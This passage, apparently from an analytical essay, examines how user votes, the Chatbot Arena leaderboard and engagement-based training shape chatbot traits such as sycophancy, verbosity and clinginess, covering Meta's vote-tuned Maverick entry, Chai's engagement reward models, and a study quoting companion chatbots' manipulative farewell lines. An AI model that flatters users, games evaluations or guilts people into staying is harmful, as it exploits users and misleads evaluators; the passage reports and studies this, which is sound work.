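OpenAI could test every version of ChatGPT's default model since 2024, including HH and GG, for sycophancy by presenting the same mistaken claims to each and scoring agreement separately from friendliness. If agreement fell with GPT-5 and stayed low while friendliness rose, the company separated the two traits. If agreement gradually rose again with each update after October 2025, users and competitors were undoing the correction.

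OpenAI also has the A/B tests it used to measure GPT-5's sycophancy online. Those tests presumably also recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies, and return visits. If people rated the less sycophantic model lower or came back less often, OpenAI removed the trait against its users' wishes, as a breeder in control could. If ratings and visits did not fall, users may not have valued the flattery much, which would explain why it was easy to remove.

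A record of OpenAI's launch decisions would show whether its promises of May 2025 had any effect, especially the decisions on candidates that won their A/B tests but worried the testers. If OpenAI has rejected or retrained some of these candidates since HH, staff judgment has become a real check on user preference, but if it has released them all, the new rules have not changed the outcome. Researchers could answer a similar question about training by comparing the weights of the reward signals before and after the code red memo.

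OpenAI could have run the retirement of GPT-4o as an experiment by letting a random half of the model's remaining users keep it for three more months, then comparing cancellations between the two halves. With 50,000 people in each half and a normal cancellation rate of 5% over the period, the comparison could have detected a difference of about 0.4 percentage points. The result would have applied only to GPT-4o's most attached users, who had the strongest reasons to leave, so it would have been close to an upper limit on the share of users who would cancel because OpenAI removed a popular trait.

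None of these data would show whether customers who miss flattery can find it elsewhere. To learn that, independent researchers would have to run the same test on competing chatbots at the same time and compare the results with where departing subscribers went. If rivals also cut sycophancy, OpenAI may have kept its users because no competitor offered a more flattering product, and the first company to offer one could still win them away.

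## Whether leaderboard votes changed how models are built

Chatbot Arena has shown rival chatbots to the same public since 2023. It records which replies people prefer, though it doesn't measure flattery, and every developer can see the resulting ranking. If developers build models to win these votes, they are all responding to the same tastes. Arena is therefore a good place to check whether competition pushes companies in one direction, and whether the traits that win votes reach the products people use.

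### How votes become a rating

A visitor writes a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their replies side by side. The visitor can keep talking to both, then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' standards, points out that hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from affecting the vote. The research organization LMSYS first ran the site, which was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

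Simply counting wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, as developers do with reward scores, and looks for the set of ratings that best explains all the votes together. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) gives the scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1:

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

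If model A has 1400 points and model B has 1300, A wins about 64% of the time. A 100-point gap is large on this leaderboard, but B still wins more than a third of the votes. The site began with Elo, the chess rating system, which gives recent games more weight. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), the current method assumes that models don't change and counts old and new votes equally.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says Arena became the de facto standard for comparing chatbots and greatly influenced the press, the industry and researchers. On 14 November 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place. A new version of GPT-4o overtook it on the 20th, and another version of Gemini regained the lead a day later. A week is too short to build a new model, so Google had probably been testing several versions at once.

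Developers usually finish with several candidates that are each better at different tasks, and a clear lead in the Arena can decide which one they release. Votes can therefore affect the second stage of selection, when developers choose among candidates, and the third, when customers read the ranking. They can also affect the first stage if developers train on Arena conversations.

### The audit and the operators' reply

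*The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by researchers at Cohere, whose own models compete in the Arena. It examّines about 2 million battles (comparisons between two models) involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025.

The best-known finding by Singh and colleagues concerns private testing. A developer could enter unreleased models under invented names, see how each one scored, and make public only the one it liked. Between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4, they counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. They identified each model's maker by asking the model who had built it, so the counts are approximate.

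Arena also showed some models much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the startup Reka. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the operators had described an efficient method that favored pairings with the most uncertain results, but the auditors saw no evidence that the site used it. Developers whose models appear in more battles can get more data. A company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every prompt the model receives, whereas a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can often request only 20% of the data.

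To measure how useful these data are, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against a small Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% at 30% and 49.9% at 70%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 30% and 70% copies scored 64.4% and 65.9%, slightly below the 66.5% scored by the copy trained without Arena data.

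The model clearly learned something specific from the Arena data, but the experiment doesn't show whether it learned what voters prefer or what they ask. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January, so a developer with one month's data has already seen some of the next month's test prompts.

Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, usually without announcing it. The withdrawn models' ratings stayed on the leaderboard while voters' questions changed. English prompts, for example, fell from over 80% of the total to nearly 50% in less than two years. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through such a shift changed the ranking of the other three.

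LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They wrote that their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter several variants if the site had capacity. They said they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. They also pointed out that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so a gain there doesn't prove a gain in the Arena.

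The operators' strongest objection was to the claim that private testing could add about 100 points to a score. That number came from a simulation in which the auditors chose how much the variants differed. The audit also reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The operators estimated the gain from luck at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

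LMArena accepted some of the criticism. It promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The label would warn readers about inflated scores, but they still wouldn't see the scores of the variants that lost.

### Lucky variants and popular variants

Suppose a developer enters the same model 27 times and publishes only the highest score. The scores will differ by chance, because different voters judge each entry on different questions. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 27 about 2.0, and the best of 50 about 2.2.

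With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points. The best of 27 identical entries would score about 13 points too high, and the best of 50 about 14, close to the operators' estimate of 11. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a sample of 4,676 Arena matches and gets 32 to 56 points for 27 variants. But so few matches, divided among many models, make each rating much noisier than usual. The paper puts the median model at 3,464 votes at launch, and with that many votes the simple calculation gives a gain of about 12 points.

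Choosing the luckiest of several identical entries doesn't change any trait, because Lewontin's condition of variation isn't met. The winner is no more pleasant or useful than the losers, and its score will drift down as new people vote.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on the live leaderboard. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The leaderboard's operators replied that the margins of error overlapped, and they were right that chance often produces a gap this large. But the researchers were concerned with exactly this effect of chance, because a developer allowed to hide the lower score would have gained several places without improving the model.

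Real candidates usually differ in their appeal, so votes can select for a trait. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of about two standard errors, so at least some of it was probably real. Suppose a company's 27 variants vary in their true appeal to voters with a standard deviation of 12 points, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 6. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 6²), or about 13.4, and the highest will be about 27 points above the average. True differences account for 144/180 of the variance, so about four-fifths of the winner's lead will last. Animal breeders make the same correction when they multiply the chosen parents' advantage over the average by heritability to predict the next generation's advantage.

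In this example, private testing mostly finds a model that voters prefer. The operators call that "a good thing" because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether the most popular variant is also the best depends on what voters reward. Testing 27 variants selects more strongly for what voters reward than testing two does.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, said that "an experimental chat version" of one of the models, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. The score put it in second place. But the Maverick that people could download was a different model from the one on LMArena. Meta's fine print described the Arena entry as "optimized for conversationality", according to a report by The Verge in the AI Incident Database.

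LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the entry's battles. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the entry's replies were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

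The fall from 2nd to 32nd somewhat exaggerates the difference because many models' scores were only marginally apart, as The Decoder noted. The experimental version fell only to fifth when LMArena adjusted its score for length and formatting, so those two factors don't explain the whole gap. The rest could reflect a friendlier tone, better conversation or other changes Meta made for the Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality elsewhere on unfinished installations of the model.

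Maverick is the clearest case of a developer building a model for votes. It supports Hendrycks's prediction that companies would tune for the leaderboard, but it counts against the idea that winning traits then spread through products. Meta gave outside programmers a version without the chat tuning, so anything they built on it started from the less popular style. Like Volkswagen's test software, the experimental Maverick did well on the test without changing what customers got. The leaderboard's operators noticed within days and changed the rules, as Boudry and Friederich would expect when people control the standard of success. Meta may still have used what it learned in later products, but neither the battles nor the ranking would show that.

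### What kind of reply wins votes

The leaderboard's operators had started measuring the effect of style in August 2024. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they asked why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, given what people said about them. They added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: reply length and the counts of headers, lists and bold phrases.

log-odds that A beats B = A's strength − B's strength + Σ γₖzₖ

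Here zₖ is the difference between the two replies in feature k, divided by their total for that feature and then put on a common scale, and γₖ is the weight voters give that feature. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore count for a lot if the other reply has 20, but for very little if it has 500. A model's strength is then an estimate of how it would do against an opponent that wrote in the same style.

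Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. Leaving out length raised the weight for lists to 0.111, so much of their apparent appeal came from the longer replies they appeared in.

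With all four style features controlled, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first, so style alone did not put it there.

Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to sort replies into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the rate expected from a 100-point rating lead, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every class except negative. Even very negative replies beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena also controlled for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick dropped, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

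These are correlations, as the operators acknowledge. A long reply may win because it explains its reasoning, and a cheerful one because the model had good news to give. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena, analyzes formatting separately from length because a longer answer may be more complete. The operators said in 2024 that they wanted to run randomized trials, which could separate a style's appeal from the quality of the answers.

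None of these features measures agreement with the user, so the better evidence on flattery in the Arena is still Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that its voters favored replies that validated people's mistaken moral claims.

Training can amplify a preference for long replies, just as it amplified flattery in the business-plan example. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a Llama model with a reward model built from English-language preferences made its replies more heavily formatted and much longer, well beyond the lengths in the reward model's own training data. Training with a reward model built from multilingual preferences slightly shortened the replies. A developer who wants shorter answers can therefore get them by changing whose preferences it trains on.

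Style control works similarly at the leaderboard level. Voters may still like long replies, but a company that cares about the adjusted ranking gains less by writing them. The correction covers only the features someone thought to include. Under the 2024 version, a developer could have gained votes with emojis and enthusiasm, and tone became a control only after people noticed that newer models were more emotional. The unadjusted votes also remain valuable as training data.

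### Whether rivals converged on one style

If Arena votes put the same pressure on every company, their chatbots should all have become wordier, more cheerful and more heavily formatted over the same period. Arena says recent models seem more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, but it gives no measurements over time. The Decoder wrote that other developers were probably tuning for the leaderboard as Meta had, but named none.

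Models still had recognizable styles in early 2025. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some used bold headers and nested lists, while others kept to plain text or a few bullet points. Grok tended toward rich language and comprehensive answers, and Gemini toward concise answers with direct openings. Both reached the top of the Arena within months of each other, so winning votes did not require a particular style.

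That comparison rules out complete convergence, but a shared pressure could still move every model in the same direction without making them alike. If every chatbot doubled its use of emojis, their ranking by emoji use would stay the same. To detect such a change, researchers would have to measure the default version of each chatbot over several years. Even if they found one, the cause might be a company's own user data, as with GPT-4o, or developers copying one another's models, rather than leaderboard votes.

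The audit's counts of private variants could help isolate Arena's effect. If Arena influenced how models are built, companies that tested many private variants there, such as Meta and Google, should have moved further toward the style voters like than developers that tested none. If academic models changed just as much, something else probably caused the change. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, so the evidence for a shared style in commercial products is weak, even though the evidence for what voters like is fairly good.

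### How much the ranking counts in late 2026

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena had reached $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluations and that every major lab used it. Developers still enter their newest models. In mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon debuted in first place with 1526 points, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Meta's Muse Wonder was third, and five of the top eight models came from Anthropic, whose restrained style had seemed a disadvantage two years earlier.

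OpenAI had no model in the top ten for general text, less than a year after the code red memo called for better use of user signals. In October, IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) had listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 29th place. A company can evidently remain a leading developer without ranking high for conversation. OpenAI did better in Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, where GPT-6 Astra was fifth in November.

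The ratings for general text are now very close. The top-ranked model would beat the tenth, which is 29 points behind, in only 54% of votes, and the 28th in about 56%. On the web page leaderboard, where voters can see whether the result works, the first would beat the tenth 68% of the time. Voters therefore distinguish more sharply between models' web pages than between their general replies, and have fairly little reason to switch from one leading chatbot to another because of how it talks.

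Ratings are so close together that small advantages are valuable to a company that wants a high rank. A company that submits 27 identical entries and publishes only the highest-rated one gains 13 points by chance, which would have lifted the tenth-placed model in November to fourth. Style could raise a rating by more. If voters still like length as much as they did in 2024, and the ranking doesn't correct for it, replies one standard deviation longer than a rival's would be worth about 43 points, nearly the gap between 28th place and first.

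## Whether time spent shapes companion chatbots

A companion app sells conversation with a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Its users may be paying for the conversation itself, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe is better off with a quick answer. A long session can therefore mean that the app is working well or that the user finds it hard to leave, and companies that train on time spent can't easily tell which.

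### What companion apps sell

Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, note that many of them have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many users over time. Keeping users slightly longer raises revenue considerably, even without new customers or higher prices. Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month and 20% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays five months and pays $50. If the company cuts cancellations to 15%, the average subscriber stays 6.7 months and pays $67.

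The time users spend chatting also costs companies money, because every reply uses computing power. Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, puts its 2026 revenue at $70 million a year and its output at 1.2 trillion tokens a day. If both figures describe the same period, it takes in about 16 cents of revenue per million tokens. Longer chats are profitable only if they lead people to subscribe, see more advertisements or come back.

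### Training on continued chatting

Chai has published more than its competitors about how it trains its chatbots on user behavior. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) thought that paying people to rank replies was slow and expensive, so in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* they trained a reward model on labels taken from what users did. The simplest label counted a reply as engaging if the user wrote back and as a failure if the user didn't. A second counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button for a new one. A third used the star ratings that the app requested for 5% of replies.

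The researchers trained reward models on up to 24 million labeled replies. Their chatbot was a version of the open model GPT-J that they had fine-tuned on novels. It wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

This filter can change what users see without changing the chatbot. If 10% of a chatbot's drafts are clingy and the reward model always ranks clingy drafts first, users will see a clingy reply 34% of the time with four drafts and 57% of the time with eight.

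The team ran short A/B tests of its reward models on live users, comparing the average number of messages per conversation with and without the filter. A reward model that predicted whether the user would write back raised conversation length by about 51%, compared with 21% for one that predicted whether the user would ask for a new reply. Users gave the top star rating 84% of the time, and a reward model that targeted that rating had no clear effect on length.

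A longer test followed new users for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would normally remain after a month, the last row means about 13% would. The retention figures have margins of error of roughly 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real, but the gap between the second and third could be chance.

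The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Irvine and colleagues write in their abstract that conversations up to 70% longer "translate" into over 30% more retention, but the version with the best retention made conversations only 17% longer. One possible explanation is that a reply can keep someone typing without being any good, whereas a request for a new reply is a direct sign of disappointment. The paper is an unfinished draft, with some numbers left blank.

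Conversation length also depends on things other than a chatbot's manner. Adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by about 3%. GPT-J was a weak model even in 2023, so the filter probably helped partly by discarding replies that made no sense. The tests show that Chai could train for time spent, but they didn't measure whether users were better off.

The filter was only culling in Godfrey-Smith's sense, because discarding replies didn't change the underlying model. Within months, in May 2023, Chai Research used reinforcement learning on the model itself to "decrease the probability a chat session ends," according to the company's own timeline. It reports further engagement gains of 20% from a new training method in March 2024 and 15% from another a year later. It doesn't explain how it measured these gains, but successive rounds of training had much the same aim.

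### A contest among thousands of models

Chai also compared whole models in *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), giving each of several models to a separate group of new users and tracking them for 30 days. It also tested a blend, picking one of three small models at random to write each reply. The blend kept more users than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a far larger model, so general ability evidently did not decide whether people stayed.

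The winner could also depend on the length of the test. One of the small models, Vicuna, started with lower retention than the others but lost its users more slowly. A company that ended the test after a few days would have underrated Vicuna, whereas a short test would have overrated warmth in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

In 2023 Chai opened the competition to outsiders. Chai Research's *Chai Prize* (2023), a press release, announced $1 million in prizes for models that did well with real users. A developer would typically fine-tune an open model such as Meta's Llama and submit it with one command. According to an engineer's account of the system, also titled *Chai Prize* and published by Chai Research, the company aimed to give developers their first feedback within about five minutes. People who had agreed to share their conversations chatted with the submitted models. After a certain number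 of messages, or when they left, the app asked them for a thumbs-up rating and a written comment. The ratings counted toward a public leaderboard, and developers in the top places won cash.

By January 2024, developers had submitted 1,211 models, according to Chai Research's *CHAIVERSE* (2024). The company combined the contest's top models and reported 40% higher engagement on day 30 than with its own models. Chai Research's *Introducing*, a later announcement, reported more than 7,000 models deployed over 12 months. Chai chose the best sets for what it called intelligence, creativity and alignment with the user's intent, and made the resulting combination the default for all app users.

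Chai's competition is the closest known case to a population of competing chatbots. The models varied because many developers built them from different data. Users' reactions gave some models a much larger audience than others. Later models could also inherit traits from successful ones, because Chai published past winners' solutions and planned to retrain the winners' models at a larger size.

But people controlled each step. Chai wrote the rules, paid the prizes, supplied entrants with data and a reward model, and decided which models reached its main product. Thumbs-up ratings determined rank in the contest, but the company's most important measure was screen time, so a model could in principle win votes and still lose its place when Chai tested it on that measure. Boudry and Friederich could reasonably call this a breeding program that Chai owned and in which thousands of people took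 part.

The contest's results also don't show which traits users favored. Chai has published engagement figures but no comparison of the winners' behavior, such as how often early and late winners flattered users or begged them to stay. Researchers could make that comparison with any winning models that can still be downloaded. If winners became clingier from one round to the next, and losing entries did so to a lesser degree, the contest would be good evidence that users' reactions can shift a trait across a population.

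### What companions reply to "goodbye"

The end of a conversation is a good place to look for the effects of rewarding time spent. Under Chai's simplest labels, a chatbot's reply counted as a success if the user sent another message, even a complaint. Wishing the user a good evening therefore counted as a failure if the user then left.

De Freitas and colleagues examined how six companion apps respond to a farewell. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say it was leaving. Two coders judged 200 responses from each app, counting a response as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

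PolyBuzz did this in 59% of its responses, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, never did it in 200 responses, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5%. Flourish focuses on mental health and wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

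| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 43 |
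| Coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.6 | 74 |
| Neutral goodbye | – | – | 0.2 | 46 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The hint of "one more thing" had by far the largest effect, keeping people for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Curiosity explained the hint's effect, and anger explained much of the extra writing after the harsher lines. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

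The experiment was somewhat artificial because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so nobody had their own reason to leave. An extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot is also a small effect, though people with a long attachment to a companion might respond more strongly to guilt. The quitting scores are stated intentions about an app that doesn't exist. Still, the direction of the first result is clear, and a reward model trained on continued chatting would likely score all five tactics above a polite farewell.

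People who read the possessive lines were much more inclined to quit than those who read a neutral goodbye, but the hint of "one more thing" didn't increase intention to quit. If a company tracked cancellations as well as time spent, market pressure could therefore remove the crudest tactics and leave the subtlest.

### Training, prompts or role-play

De Freitas and colleagues do not establish what caused the manipulative farewells. Developers may have trained for them, knowingly or not, or written instructions that tell a companion to keep people talking. The chatbots may also have been playing their roles, since lovers in fiction often object when someone leaves.

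How often each tactic appeared is evidence against training on time spent as the main cause. If companies had optimized farewells to keep users chatting, hinting at "one more thing" should have been the most common tactic, because it worked best. It accounted for only 16% of manipulative replies, while the two least effective tactics were the most common. That pattern looks more like dialogue from romantic fiction than the result of long training to hold attention. Training might still have amplified habits the models already had, as in the business-plan example.

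Chai trained its models to prolong sessions more openly than the other companies did, yet it had the lowest rate of clingy replies to farewells among the five commercial apps. Its reward models also penalized replies that users asked to replace, which may have discouraged clingy ones. Farewells appeared in only about 12% of conversations in two of the datasets De Freitas and colleagues examined, so a reward model may learn little about them.

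Role-play can explain some of the differences. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users of these apps can choose a character such as a jealous boyfriend. Chai's users also build their own characters. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) describes how keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent" shape everything the character writes. But Replika offers a single companion, and it still produced manipulative farewells 31% of the time.

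A company could quickly separate these causes. It would send the same farewells to the same character with and without the reward model choosing among drafts, then repeat the test with a neutral character and with the company's own instructions removed. If only the reward model made a difference, users' past behavior would be the likely source. If the character made a difference, users would still have some influence, because they decide which characters become popular, but the behavior could arise without anyone training the chatbot to discourage users from leaving.

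### Replika's reversal

Users can influence a chatbot's traits directly, as the case of Replika shows. Many subscribers treated their Replika chatbot as a romantic partner, and in February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play. Users described something like grief, as some of GPT-4o's admirers would two years later, and many protested. In March Luka let people who had joined before February 1, but not newer users, switch back to the earlier version.

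Users clearly influenced which version survived, through complaints as well as the threat of cancellation. Market selection would require users to leave for competitors, and the strength of their reaction doesn't show how many would have done so. Luka also restored the feature only for existing customers, so its use will fade as they leave. The company could therefore keep its most attached subscribers without basing its long-term plans on what they wanted.

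### Users' reactions and the company's goal

The strongest evidence of selection by users comes from Chai's randomized tests. Users who saw the filtered replies stayed longer than similar users who didn't, and the company adopted the filter. The contest is weaker evidence that users select whole models, because ratings affected which models Chai noticed but the company made the final selection. In both cases, most users wrote back or closed the app without intending to change the product, which fits Darwin's concept of unconscious selection fairly well.

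Chai chose what to optimize using those reactions. Results from the same users and the same chatbot differed depending on whether the company rewarded continued chatting or penalized requests for a new reply. Making screen time the main measure was a business decision that users didn't ask for, and managers could have chosen differently. When Chai began training larger models in November 2025, it said the goal was "increasing user revenue and screentime", and a month later it reported that both had risen by 25%.

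It is harder to determine how freely they could have done so. Flourish shows that an app can let people leave politely, but the dataset it shared with De Freitas and colleagues contained only 20,810 completed conversations in a year, while Chai had over a million daily users by early 2025. This gap is more likely due to the many other differences between a new wellness app and an entertainment app with millions of characters than to Flourish's polite farewells. A fair test would need two apps that differ mainly in whether they train for time spent, and would follow both until one had to change its approach.

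### How rules change what succeeds

Until recently, companion apps in the United States rarely lost money by keeping users too long, though they could lose it by boring them. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's maker, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* lists the inquiry among several new pressures on the industry. The FTC is using its 6(b) power, which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

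California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companion apps to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, to have procedures for suicidal users, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. A reminder does little to change which chatbot is most profitable, but the right to sue under the law may do more. Mondaq's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) puts damages at $1,000 per violation. If Chai still has about a million daily users, its revenue is roughly $70 a year per user, so a successful claim for one violation would equal a year's revenue from about 14 users.

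California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, which replaced the older rules for minors. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* sets out the default settings for children:

- one hour of continuous use and two hours a day
- no push notifications
- no lasting memory of past conversations, with some exceptions from age 16

Only a parent can change these defaults. Once a child reaches the daily limit, a chatbot that is better at holding attention gains no extra time. The limit matters less for a child who usually chats for 20 minutes, since a chatbot that urges the child not to leave could still add ten more.

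New York has restricted the traits themselves in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, and that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) lists the features that companies may no longer offer to people under 18, including flattery, emotional appeals, claims of a personal relationship, and the use of personal details a minor shared in an earlier session. Most of the farewells in the table above would probably violate the law. The state attorney general can sue, and the penalties reported in Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) include shutting down the chatbot. But Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, so courts may have to decide how much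 friendliness it allows.

These newer restrictions mostly don't apply to adults. California allows a company to skip age checks if it gives everyone the protections meant for children, but a company that earns its money from adults' long sessions has a strong reason to check ages instead. Holding users' attention could then become a liability in the market for children while remaining as profitable as before in the market for adults. Federal law hasn't changed this. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reported that the GUARD Act, which would ban companions that simulate relationships with minors, passed a Senate committee in April 2026 and was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate in June.

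Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million, partly over weak age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker over Emilie, a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. A user had created Emilie, and people had interacted with it more than 45,000 times by mid-April (Mondaq, *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*). The company replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. It had settled with the family of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming a relationship with one of its characters, and in 2025 it ended open-ended chat for users under 18.

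Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The app still had more than 20 million monthly users, according to a filing by state attorneys general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company blamed serious legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, according to American reports relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN in *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів*. Hendrycks's argument suggests that apps which hold attention should grow, and Chai has grown. Character.AI held the attention of many more people and still failed, which shows that attention alone can't keep a company alive. Its costs may have mattered as much as its lawsuits, so the bankruptcy doesn't prove that regulation has reversed the direction of selection.

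Those users' behavior may still have influence after the bankruptcy. In their court filing, 40 attorneys general wrote that the company had used chats and usage patterns to make money and train its product (National Law Review, *Privacy Tip #512*). Those records are now among the assets for sale. The states also warned that the company had adopted its limits on minors voluntarily and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY*, 2026).

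## Whether traits nobody rewarded change along with rewarded ones

A company that trains a chatbot to sound warmer may also get one that makes more factual mistakes, even though nobody rewarded the mistakes. Biologists would then call accuracy a correlated trait, one that changes because it is linked to another trait under selection. If language models have many such links, knowing what users reward isn't enough to predict how chatbots will change. Even a developer that controls every release could end up with traits it didn't choose.

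### How selection on one trait moves another

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to measure selection when traits vary together. They separate selection within a generation, which needs no inheritance, from the evolutionary response, the change that reaches the next generation. Godfrey-Smith relied on much the same distinction when he called culling only part of natural selection. The usual equation for the response comes from earlier work by Lande, according to Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014):

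Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in the average of each trait. The selection gradients, β, give the strength of selection on each trait when the others stay the same. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances, which record how much each trait varies and how closely each pair varies together. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in chatbot training.) For two traits, the equation becomes:

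change in trait 1 = variance of trait 1 × β₁ + covariance × β₂

change in trait 2 = covariance × β₁ + variance of trait 2 × β₂

Suppose a chatbot's reply length and accuracy each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If selection has a gradient of −1 on length and 0 on accuracy, length falls by 1 and accuracy falls by 0.8.

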